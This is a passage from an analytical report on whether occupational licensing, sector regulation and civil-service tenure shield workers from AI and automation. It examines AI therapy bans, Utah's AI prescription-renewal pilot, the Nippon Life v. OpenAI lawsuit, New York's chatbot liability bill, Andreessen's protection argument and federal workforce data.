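| Blocked | Electronic recording in most major cases, California | Legislature | Restriction in force for decades, despite a shortage of reporters |
| Blocked | Self-service petrol, New Jersey | Legislature | Banned since 1949 |
| Delayed | Telemedicine without a first visit, Texas | Medical board | Legislature allowed it in 2017, after six years of dispute |
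| Delayed | Self-service petrol, Oregon | Legislature | Banned in 1951, allowed statewide in 2023 |
| Delayed | Smaller train crews, United States | State laws and union agreements | Freight crews fell from about five to two over several decades |
| Reshaped | LegalZoom's documents, North Carolina | State Bar | Allowed if a lawyer reviews each template |
| Overturned | Quicken Family Lawyer, Texas | Unauthorised practice committee | Legislature changed the law within five months |
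| Overturned | Vizaline's boundary maps, Mississippi | Surveyors' board | Board settled in 2020, after three years |

In five of these cases, a board or committee tried to apply a licence to a new technology, and only North Carolina's surveyors got what they wanted. The restrictions that legislatures wrote for a specific technology did much better, and only Oregon's is no longer in force. This counts against the protection argument, which assumes that existing law will hold. Occupations seem to need new laws to keep machines out, and therefore political influence when the machines arrive. Optometrists in South Carolina had enough influence, but the lawyers on the Texas committee evidently did not. Several states have been writing such laws for AI since 2025.

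### Why these cases are a poor sample

Ten disputes can't show how often licences stop machines, partly because famous disputes are unusual. Suppose 100 technologies could do some licensed work (the figures are invented). Boards ignore 60 of them, 30 companies give up after a warning letter, and ten go to court, where five win. Anyone who studied only the court cases would conclude that half get through, when 65% do. If boards ignored only 30 and 60 companies gave up, the court cases would look the same, but only 35% would get through.

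Both kinds of missing case exist. Allensworth sat in on dozens of board meetings in Nashville and saw some of the companies that gave up. A programmer was selling face-recognition software to schools and hospitals when Tennessee's alarm installers' board decided he needed an alarm installer's licence. Getting one would have taken months, and competitors caught up with him. The veterinary board stopped a group of technicians who wanted to care for sick pets in their owners' homes and give them medicines that the owners normally gave themselves. North Carolina's surveyors' board has sent cease-and-desist letters to at least half a dozen drone companies, according to the Institute for Justice, but only Jones's case is well known.

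At the other extreme, engineers adopted computer-aided design without any famous lawsuit, because it made licence holders more productive. An engineer still signed the drawings, but firms probably needed fewer of the unlicensed drafters who had prepared them. Such cases leave hardly any trace in court records, but they matter most for the protection argument, since AI is likely to reach many workers through an employer who already holds the licence.

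The sample is also skewed because the Institute for Justice, which represented the companies in both mapping cases and the eye-test case, has reason to pick sympathetic clients and challenge rules that look hard to defend.

### What would count as better evidence

A systematic study would start by listing the machines and programs that took over part of a licensed occupation's work, including those that nobody fought over. It would then compare states that licensed the occupation at the time with states that did not, measuring how quickly the technology spread and how many people kept their jobs. Carollo and colleagues have already collected the dates of the licensing laws, but researchers would still need matching records of technology and employment.

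A simple comparison would make licensed occupations look safer from automation than unlicensed ones, even if licences did nothing, because states have mostly licensed work that was hard to automate. They have hardly ever licensed manufacturing work, where machines replaced the most people, and telephone operators had no licence either.

The timing of the laws could also mislead. If workers already in an occupation seek a licence when a machine threatens their jobs, as they seem to have done when immigration brought competition, the states with licences will be those where jobs were most at risk. A licence could then look useless because employment fell in those states, even if it had slowed the fall.

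Doctors and lawyers, the occupations people most want to know about, are the hardest to study because every state licenses them, which leaves no unlicensed state for comparison. Researchers could compare countries instead. In England, for example, anyone may draft a will for pay, while many American states treat that as practising law. A study of how online wills affected the number of people who write wills in each place would be a better guide than another lawsuit.

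## How licensing law treats AI in therapy, prescribing and legal advice

Illinois and six other states have banned AI therapy chatbots, while Utah has suspended some of its licensing rules so that AI can renew prescriptions. In a case about legal advice, an insurance company has asked a federal judge in Chicago to apply a nineteenth-century statute to ChatGPT. New York legislators have been considering a bill that would make chatbot owners pay for harm caused by bad professional advice.

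### Therapy chatbots

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Nevada and Illinois acted first, in the summer of 2025, and both also restricted how human therapists may use AI.

Illinois requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public, including online. Licensed therapists may not let AI talk with clients as a therapist would, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation.

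Therapists have more freedom to use AI when the client isn't there. They may use it for scheduling, billing, reminders, notes and records, as long as they take full responsibility for what it produces. The client must agree before software records or transcribes a session.

Nevada's law deals more directly with the companies. They may not offer an AI system programmed to provide mental health care that would need a licence if a person provided it, or claim that their product can provide such care. The fine can reach $15,000. Therapists may use AI for administrative work but not to treat patients, and public schools may not use it to do a counsellor's job.

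Under the Illinois and Nevada laws, a teenager can still tell ChatGPT about a panic attack. Illinois exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and companies sell general-purpose chatbots as assistants. The laws are therefore hardest on companies that openly build therapy software. The maker of one such app, Ash, blocked users in Illinois and complained that the state had banned products like Ash while still allowing general-purpose chatbots.

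Supporters of these laws have good reason to worry about safety. In 2023 an American charity for people with eating disorders withdrew its chatbot after it gave users dieting tips. Several families have since sued AI companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

The charge of protectionism also has some merit. The Illinois association of social workers, whose members compete with therapy chatbots, campaigned for the state's law. More than 120 million Americans live in areas that the federal government counts as short of mental health professionals, so many of them have no therapist to see instead of a chatbot. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested a chatbot called Therabot in a randomised trial of 210 adults and reported in 2025 that depression symptoms fell by about half on average among users diagnosed with depression. The comparison group was on a waiting list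 and staff monitored the conversations, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot matches a human therapist or would be safe unsupervised. But Illinois gives a chatbot no way to qualify, however good the evidence for it becomes, which is hard to justify on safety grounds alone.

A California bill, SB 903, would have banned companies from advertising chatbots as therapy and added rules for AI in formal health care, according to *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) from The Professions Cloud, a guide to AI tools for professionals. California already forbids AI products to imply that a licensed health professional is behind their advice, but that rule, like a law reserving a professional title, does not limit what a chatbot can talk about.

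### How Utah let software renew prescriptions

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but in 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. In January 2026 the state announced that software from the health company Doctronic would renew prescriptions under such a waiver. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

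The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The state's licensing division promises not to treat this as unlawful practice, or to act against a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber on these renewals. The prescription can therefore carry a licensed person's name even if that person never looked at the case. Patients who are harmed can still sue.

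To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity online, uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It may not start a prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

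Doctors are meant to check less as the pilot goes on. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the pharmacy receives anything. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in a letter of 20 April asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

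The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that the board's role is advisory. Texas's medical board, by contrast, had been able to write a rule against Teladoc. Utah has since set up a joint working group with its board.

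Other doctors' organisations took the board's side. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), whose members work in internal medicine, urged the board to oppose renewals without a doctor's approval until independent evidence showed that such renewals were safe. It also warned that doctors could become less careful in their checks if they came to trust the AI too readily.

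The state's best answer is that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed out in a memo of 6 May that covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with limited review of recent test results. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. By one estimate, 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. Requiring the AI to see a patient's full medical record would hold it to a standard that several human services don't meet.

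The memo acknowledges that this comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Doctronic's software mostly handles long-term illness, where changes in blood tests and blood pressure matter most. The office therefore proposed that Doctronic ask patients for access to their records or offer them a free video appointment, and let them decline both. It also wanted patients on some blood thinners to see a doctor after about 90 days, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, removed from the list.

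Money is a weaker motive for the doctors here than for therapists. Doctronic's own proposal describes prescription renewals as a drain on doctors' time and a cause of burnout, and few people lobby to keep work like that. The doctors may be more worried about what AI will be allowed to do next. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law and policy, considers most of the drugs in the pilot low risk but warns of "scope creep".

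### The first results

The state published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They wanted more information about the rest. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those.

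When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. The agreement rate rises to 97% if approval by either doctor counts. This method favors the AI because the second doctor did not review the cases the first had approved, and might have objected to some of them.

Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. The number of patients is also too small to reveal rare mistakes. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), 250 renewals would include no dangerous ones about 78% of the time, and 1,250 renewals, one for each patient in the first two phases, would include none about 29% of the time. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reported no serious safety incidents about three months in, which is encouraging but weak evidence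 of safety. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits at that point.

Doctronic's contract with the state doesn't set a minimum rate of agreement with doctors. Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric medicines in a later Utah pilot, has to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Neither of Doctronic's figures would be enough if the state measures agreement the same way for both companies. But in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, state officials reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and if that is right, many doctors would also fall short of Legion's thresholds.

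Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every renewal. The agreement and the state's April letter both require doctors to review every case in the second phase, though Fierce Healthcare describes that phase as a check on a 10% sample.

The agreement's 12-month term began with the last signature, on 24 October 2025, and ended on 24 October 2026. It can be extended once, by up to 12 months, so any Doctronic renewals in December 2026 depend on that extension. On 9 October, Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still listed Doctronic as one of four pilots, with Legion, Nolla and August AI. Two of the state's large health systems had also joined the experiment, and officials had about 40 more proposals to assess.

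### ChatGPT and the Illinois insurance case

In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America and gave up the right to reopen it. About a year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he told her she couldn't. According to Nippon, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and got the answer that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write her own court papers. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, counts 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, gives the insurer's total as more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, including one with a citation that ChatGPT had made up.

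Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that the company interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the court process and practised law without a licence. Two Illinois laws could support the last claim. One, from the 1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising law, and the other, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit for a company with a chatbot, but Nippon relied on the older one. The judge may therefore have to decide whether a law written for unlicensed people covers a company's software.

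In May OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that users are responsible for how they use ChatGPT and that a program that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent the claims require. This argument addresses the first two claims more than the charge of unlicensed practice. Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency, since it also praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice. Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, and pointed to a report on a security incident in which OpenAI described its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

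In 1841, the Illinois Supreme Court gave the traditional reason for barring unlicensed people from practicing law, which was to protect clients from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Dela Torre's experience fits that description well. AI's mistakes have also hurt other people who represented themselves. A Missouri appeals court ordered one to pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases.

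But the rules also protected lawyers from competition. In the mid-nineteenth century, New Hampshire let any citizen over 21 practise law, and Indiana let any voter. Corporations became stronger competitors later in the century, when they began doing legal work without lawyers, and Illinois banned them from practising law in 1917. Today many people can't afford a lawyer. People representing themselves filed half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025, and two recent studies found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by such people. If chatbots had to refuse them, most would probably go without help instead of hiring someone.

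The case also harmed Dela Torre's opponent, Nippon, which had to answer every filing, so ChatGPT probably made work for lawyers here. But licensing laws are not mainly meant to protect opponents. *Designed to Cross*, by Eran Kahana, a lawyer who writes for Stanford Law School, treats the dispute as one about product design and argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to refuse requests that go beyond general legal information. A court could require that without deciding whether software can practise law.

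### New York's liability bill

New York's S7263 would make whoever owns, operates or deploys a chatbot liable for its bad professional advice. As Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in April 2025, the bill would bar a chatbot's owner from letting it give any substantive response or advice that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give. Users could sue for the damage, even if the owner had told them they were talking to a machine. The May 2026 version, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), defines the covered professions by the sections of state law that license them, including medicine, dentistry, pharmacy, nursing, engineering and architecture.

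The case for the bill is that someone should pay when a chatbot's advice injures a person who trusted it. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California over her death. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A law like New York's would give parents in their position a clearer claim.

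The case against the bill is that its original wording covered much more than impersonation, the word in its title. A chatbot that explained a blood test accurately could put its owner at legal risk. Companies might make their chatbots refuse medical or engineering questions, and people who can't afford a professional would lose free help that is often good. The bill would also have been stricter with software than the law usually is with books, since a publisher can sell a medical guide without a licence. A narrower version that punished false claims to be a licensed professional would address the deception and preserve most of the help.

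The bill hasn't become law. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, as it had in June 2025. The Assembly's version had reached its third reading, the last stage before a vote, on 1 June. If the bill doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year session ends at the close of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

### Which of these rules would keep people in work

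Illinois's therapy law would probably protect the most jobs, because it requires a person to conduct the session. In an invented example, a therapist works 35 hours a week, with 25 one-hour sessions and ten hours of paperwork. If AI cuts the paperwork to two hours, which Illinois allows, the therapist can hold 33 sessions a week. If a state instead let AI conduct the sessions and had a therapist spend six minutes checking each one, one therapist could cover 350 sessions a week.

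| Rule | Sessions one therapist can cover in a week | Therapists needed for 2,500 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 100 |
| AI does paperwork only, as in Illinois | 33 | 76 |
| AI conducts sessions and a therapist checks each one | 350 | 8 |

The 24 therapists whose jobs Illinois's rule wouldn't protect in this example would probably still find clients, because many places are short of therapists. General-purpose chatbots are a bigger threat. If a fifth of clients found a free chatbot good enough, the remaining work would need only 61 therapists, and the Illinois law does little to prevent clients from switching.

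Utah's pilot at first changes only who signs renewals, but later phases would also remove most of the checking. Suppose doctors handle 100,000 renewal requests a year at three minutes each, or 5,000 hours. At the pilot's early approval rate, the AI would approve 72,000 requests and pass 28,000 to a doctor. In the final phase doctors would also check up to 10% of the approvals, or 7,200, bringing their total to about 1,760 hours. That would cut the work by about two-thirds, but the hours saved would equal those of fewer than two full-time doctors. Most Utah counties have too few primary care doctors, so hardly anyone would lose a job. The same arrangement would affect jobs far more in an occupation that consists mostly of routine approvals.

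A victory for Nippon would mainly keep AI companies from serving the public directly. Law firms could still use AI and employ fewer junior lawyers and paralegals, because the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance lets lawyers use it if they carefully review the results. The ruling might bring some clients back to small practices, but only those who could afford a lawyer.

New York's bill would affect chatbots by raising companies' costs. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers its AI, and other companies could buy similar insurance. If the premium came to $5 a consultation (an invented figure), a chatbot would still be far cheaper than a doctor. The bill would protect jobs only if insurers refused to cover chatbots or charged so much that companies stopped offering them. Big companies could afford the premiums more easily than small companies, so the bill might reduce the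 number of chatbots more than it reduced their use.

Utah is already considering a permanent arrangement, and its officials have asked the medical board to help assess four long-term models, according to the State of Utah slides. One would give the AI itself a physician's licence. The Food and Drug Administration would evaluate its training, and the AI would complete a "digital residency" under state supervision and face the same kind of enforcement as doctors. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah had already in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Under a formal licence, the law would no longer require a doctor's name on the prescription, and a single program could serve the whole state at once, far more patients than one doctor can see.

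## Whether government and regulated industries are a refuge from automation

Marc Andreessen's version of the protection argument covers whole sectors of the economy and doesn't depend on any particular licence or chatbot law. The argument in his March 2023 essay, published as pmarca, is roughly as follows.

1. Law and regulation keep new technology out of health care, education, housing and government.
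2. Prices therefore rise in those sectors and fall in the others.
3. So the regulated sectors take up a growing share of spending, and eventually 99% of it.
4. That spending pays for people's jobs.
5. So AI can't raise overall unemployment.

Andreessen never states the fourth step, but the conclusion needs it, because a sector can take in more money without hiring more people.

In October 2025, Marc Andreessen gave a shorter version of this argument on a podcast, saying that jobs will change far more slowly than people fear because many are "licensed or unionized or civil service" (Burleigh, 2025, *Billionaire investor Marc Andreessen says AI destroying jobs and making everyone poor*). By March 2026 he was saying that companies blaming layoffs on AI had far too many staff and wanted an excuse to cut them (Angelo, 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*). Even if he is right, the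 people laid off still need new jobs.

### How rising costs can keep people employed

The second and third steps resemble what economists call Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. Their best-known example was live music. A Beethoven string quartet takes four players about as long to perform now as it did in 1800, but the players' pay has to rise along with everyone else's or they will leave for other work. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to factory goods, which take less labour to make every year.

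Suppose a country has 100 workers, half making televisions and half teaching. New machines let each factory worker make five times as many televisions, and factory pay rises fivefold. Schools have to match that pay to keep their teachers. People now earn more, so they buy twice as many televisions and more teaching.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Televisions per factory worker per year | 20 | 100 |
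| Pupils per teacher | 20 | 20 |
| Yearly pay of every worker | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of a television | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of a year's teaching for one pupil | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Factory workers | 50 | 20 |
| Teachers | 50 | 80 |

Teaching grows from 50% to 80% of both jobs and spending, although no teacher works any differently. Everyone still has a job, as Andreessen predicts, but 30 factory workers have to become teachers, and most would need training and a licence first. So even if cost disease keeps total employment up, it gives governments a reason to pay for retraining. The result also depends on people wanting 1,600 school places instead of 1,000. If they wanted only 1,000, and bought nothing else instead, 30 people would be out of work.

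Baumol thought prices rise because some work simply takes human time, while Andreessen blames regulation, as does the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, in *AI's real job threat is to Washington, not workers*. The economists Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, both critics of regulation, mostly sided with Baumol in 2019, attributing rising prices in health care and education mainly to the rising pay of skilled workers.

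How long these jobs are safe from AI depends on which explanation is right. If regulation is the cause, it will keep AI out of these sectors until the law changes, however good AI gets. If Baumol is right, the jobs are safe only while the work needs human time, and software that could teach or diagnose well would remove the need for them.

### Protection as a harm

Andreessen criticizes this protection. He complains that a university degree is on course to cost $1 million and that nobody has a serious plan to fix this. He also said on the podcast that ChatGPT is almost certainly a better doctor than most people have, but that it cannot legally be their doctor. In his view, then, protecting doctors' jobs leaves patients with worse care.

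If protected services keep getting more expensive while a cheap alternative gets better, more voters and businesses will want the law changed, which weakens the argument that regulated jobs are a refuge. Utah let software renew prescriptions partly because many residents had no regular doctor. Andreessen's own firm has put tens of millions of dollars into Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state regulation of AI. Those campaigns are mostly about rules for AI companies, not licences, but they show that the law could change.

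The writer Richard Hanania is just as confident that people needn't worry about AI taking their jobs, although he finds both utopian and dystopian outcomes from AI easy to imagine. He points out that in data from 1901 to 2021, the American unemployment rate looks completely normal in recent decades despite all the new technology. He concludes that people who want to restrict technology to save jobs are always wrong in the long run. A doctor who commented on his essay praised its point about make-work and said that doctors' jobs benefit doctors far more than patients. If many jobs exist for reasons other than usefulness, better machines may not eliminate them.

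Hanania concedes that opponents of technology can seem right over a short period, or about one small group or industry. This is a large concession for retraining policy, because the telephone operators who lost their jobs to dial switching were such a group.

Both writers also rely on the unemployment rate, which counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The American rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, partly because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The labour force shrank by a million over the year, and retirement and lower immigration probably explain much of that. But displaced workers who stop looking for work would not be counted as unemployed in the rate that Andreessen says can't rise.

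### How many people these sectors employ

The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' October 2026 counts of payroll jobs by industry. It puts public schools and universities under education so that no job is counted twice in the first three rows.

| Sector | Jobs | Share of all payroll jobs | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 18.6 million | 11.7% | +377,000 |
| Education, public and private | 14.9 million | 9.3% | −36,000 |
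| Government, except education | 12.5 million | 7.9% | −16,000 |
| Insurance | 2.9 million | 1.8% | −90,000 |
| All payroll jobs | 159.3 million | 100% | +885,000 |

Health care, education and government together employ about 29% of these workers. Adding all of construction, since Andreessen includes housing, raises the share to 34%. He could reply that he was writing about spending, but the argument is supposed to show that jobs are safe, and about two-thirds of them are in other industries.

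Among health care, education and government, only health care is growing. It accounted for more than two-fifths of the year's net increase in jobs, while the other two shrank slightly. In November 2026 health care added another 17,000 jobs and government lost 12,000.

Licences don't seem to explain much of health care's growth. Employment in home health care, where many of the workers are aides who need little training, rose by 4.4% over the year. In doctors' offices, where licences matter most, it rose by 0.9%. An ageing population's need for physical help explains this pattern better than law does. Health care may well be a refuge, but many of the jobs it offers are badly paid ones that machines can't yet do. Regulation isn't necessary for job growth either. Bloomberg Law's *Just Two Sectors Account for 100% of US Job Growth in 2025* (November 2025) reported that all of that year's net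 growth had come from health care and social assistance together with leisure and hospitality.

Insurance is heavily regulated but can still cut jobs. States license insurers and their agents, and many also approve prices, yet the industry lost 3% of its jobs in a year. The figures don't show whether AI contributed. But insurance regulators mostly care whether companies can pay claims and treat customers fairly, and do little to regulate how many people process the paperwork.

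Andreessen's list of licensed, unionised and civil service jobs covers more people than any of these sectors, but the three groups overlap heavily. A public school teacher, for example, may belong to all three. Union protection also lasts only as long as the contract. The dockworkers' contract on the American East and Gulf coasts bars fully automated port equipment until September 2030, when the union will have to negotiate that clause again.

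### Rules that forbid AI and rules that slow it

Few rules forbid the use of AI, though Andreessen calls it "illegal" across most of the economy. Illinois forbids AI to conduct therapy, but most other rules in health care and education instead make adoption slower and more expensive. For example, a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell software for reading scans. The agency had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI by 2025. Hospitals and schools must protect patients' and pupils' records, and public bodies often have to invite bids before they buy anything.

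Doctors and public school teachers were already using AI widely before 2026. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of doctors who used AI at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. In a Gallup survey, 60% of public school teachers said they had used it in the 2024–25 school year. Both figures are probably higher now, but they include any use, and most of that use was for notes, summaries and lesson materials.

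Government agencies seem more cautious. Federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, many of them small. In August 2026, *What AI's workplace adoption means for government agencies* (Breeden, 2026) described officials as still testing ways to adopt uses already common in other workplaces. A federal memo that month urged agencies to use AI to hire people faster, according to *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026).

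The first step of Andreessen's argument is false as written, because technology does get into these sectors. A weaker claim, that regulation determines which tasks AI takes over first and how quickly, is more plausible. Teachers can use software to write quizzes long before schools can replace teachers with it, partly because accreditors expect human teachers.

Rules that delay AI can help people who already have jobs. A five-year delay may let a 60-year-old clerk reach retirement, but a 30-year-old in the same office will face the same problem at 35, with more to lose. The delay helps the younger clerk only if governments use the five years to prepare, so such rules are a reason to start preparing early.

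### What protects officials' jobs

Civil servants usually have tenure, which makes them hard to dismiss. An American federal agency that wants to remove an employee for poor work or misconduct must generally give notice and reasons, and the employee can appeal. But tenure does not oblige the government to keep the post. Federal agencies may lay people off because of a reorganisation, a smaller budget or a smaller workload. If AI did half of an office's work, the smaller workload could be legal grounds for layoffs.

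An agency can also shrink without dismissing anyone, and tenure does not help the people it would otherwise have hired. For example, if an office of 100 lost 6% of its staff each year to retirement and resignation (a hypothetical rate) and replaced none of them, it would have 54 people after ten years.

A law that requires a human decision protects the work itself from automation. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan or a cancelled benefit would normally count. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

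Article 22 makes exceptions when automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must still let people ask for a human to step in.

Giving people the right to request human review protects far fewer jobs than requiring a human to make every decision. A hypothetical office that decides 50,000 claims a year, at an hour each, needs 25 officials working 2,000 hours a year. If software decides every claim and 4% of applicants ask for a person to review the decision, one official can handle all 2,000 requests.

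Germany has used the exception for decisions that a law authorises. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has let a machine issue an official decision with no human involvement if another law allows it for that kind of decision and the official would have had no discretion. Under these conditions, a machine may grant a benefit that the law guarantees to everyone below a certain income, but it may not decide whether to waive a late fee when the law leaves that choice to the office. Tax law allows fully automated assessments, but an official handles any return that needs a closer look.

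German officials have not lost their jobs in large numbers as a result. The public sector employed about 4.7 million people in 2017 and 5.4 million in 2024, partly because of hiring in schools, nurseries and the police. The main civil service union says several hundred thousand posts are unfilled. Many German officials have lifetime tenure, but the staff shortage protects them at least as well, because an office can automate its routine decisions and still need everyone it has.

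Governments can rewrite such limits. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025 so that companies can automate most significant decisions if they include safeguards. The European Commission proposed loosening the EU's own article that November. But scandals give officials a good reason to keep people involved even where the law allows full automation. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian programme nicknamed Robodebt used automated income averaging to demand money from more than 400,000 welfare recipients. Many of them owed nothing, and the government had to repay them.

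### Jobs that rules create

Rules also create work for people who show that an organisation has followed them. The United States has roughly 400,000 compliance officers, and banks employ many more people to check customers and payments. New rules about AI will probably add to this work.

But a typical rule requires a result and one responsible person. American banks must monitor payments for signs of money laundering, report suspicious ones and name an officer in charge. No law sets the number of analysts who must review the alerts, most of which are harmless. At a hypothetical bank with 100 analysts, software that could safely dismiss 80% of the alerts would reduce the number needed to about 20, plus the officer. The GDPR similarly requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer and forbids them to punish that person for doing the job, but a whole group of companies may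 share one officer.

As with licensed work, one signature can then cover a great deal of machine output. If paperwork becomes easier to produce, regulators might ask for more of it, which could save some of the jobs. But software would write most of the extra reports, so this would be an odd way to protect workers.

### The American federal staff cuts

A civil service can shrink quickly without AI, as the American one has since 2025. According to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, the combined staff of 22 large agencies fell by 11.3% in 2025, from about 2.27 million to 2.01 million. Some 378,000 people left and agencies hired 127,000. The Department of Education lost 46% of its staff and the Treasury 26%, while the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, lost only 1%.

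About 6,300 departures, or 2%, were formal layoffs. About 83% of the people who left had resigned or retired, including about 129,000 who accepted an offer to stop work, keep their pay for some months and then leave. Many did so after the president had ordered agencies to prepare for layoffs, so describing their departures as voluntary overstates how freely they left.

The legal protections worked to some extent. Courts suspended several rounds of dismissals, though higher courts let some resume. Congress cancelled the layoffs that agencies had begun in October 2025 and blocked new ones until the end of January 2026. But no law made agencies replace the people who resigned, and the president froze most hiring in January 2025 and later extended the freeze indefinitely.

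The cuts have mostly lasted. The federal government still had 258,108 fewer employees in September 2026 than in January 2025, according to *Workforce Changes* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), though some of the defence figures were incomplete. Agencies had refilled 20,600 of the posts that people left under the resignation offers, Newhouse (2026) reports in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*. OPM responded that about 85% remained unfilled.

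AI could make these cuts easier to keep, though it did not cause them. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions, lost 8,146 employees in 2025 and hired 91, and has moved more of its phone calls to an automated agent. Employers usually automate work and then cut staff, but a government under a hiring freeze may do the reverse, because the work still has to be done.

Nearly nine in ten government employees work for states, cities and school districts, where total employment barely changed over the year to October 2026. Their jobs depend more on tax revenue, and state and local governments cut several hundred thousand of them after the 2008 financial crisis. If AI displaced many taxpayers, state and local budgets would shrink too, putting public jobs at risk just when other workers most needed a refuge.

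The federal government has also weakened tenure. In February 2026 OPM issued a rule creating a new category for career officials who influence policy, with different rights to notice and appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). In June President Trump moved about 8,000 posts into this category and gave agencies one week to reclassify them, as Wagner (2026) reports in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*. The people in those posts lost most of their protection against dismissal without a new law from Congress.

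The courts still set some limits on firing government staff. In October 2026 a federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that the administration could not rely on the president's constitutional powers to fire people in breach of civil service law, as Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge*. The ruling concerns dismissals, so an agency can still wait for staff to leave and have software do their work.

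## What licences and accreditation cost workers who must change occupation

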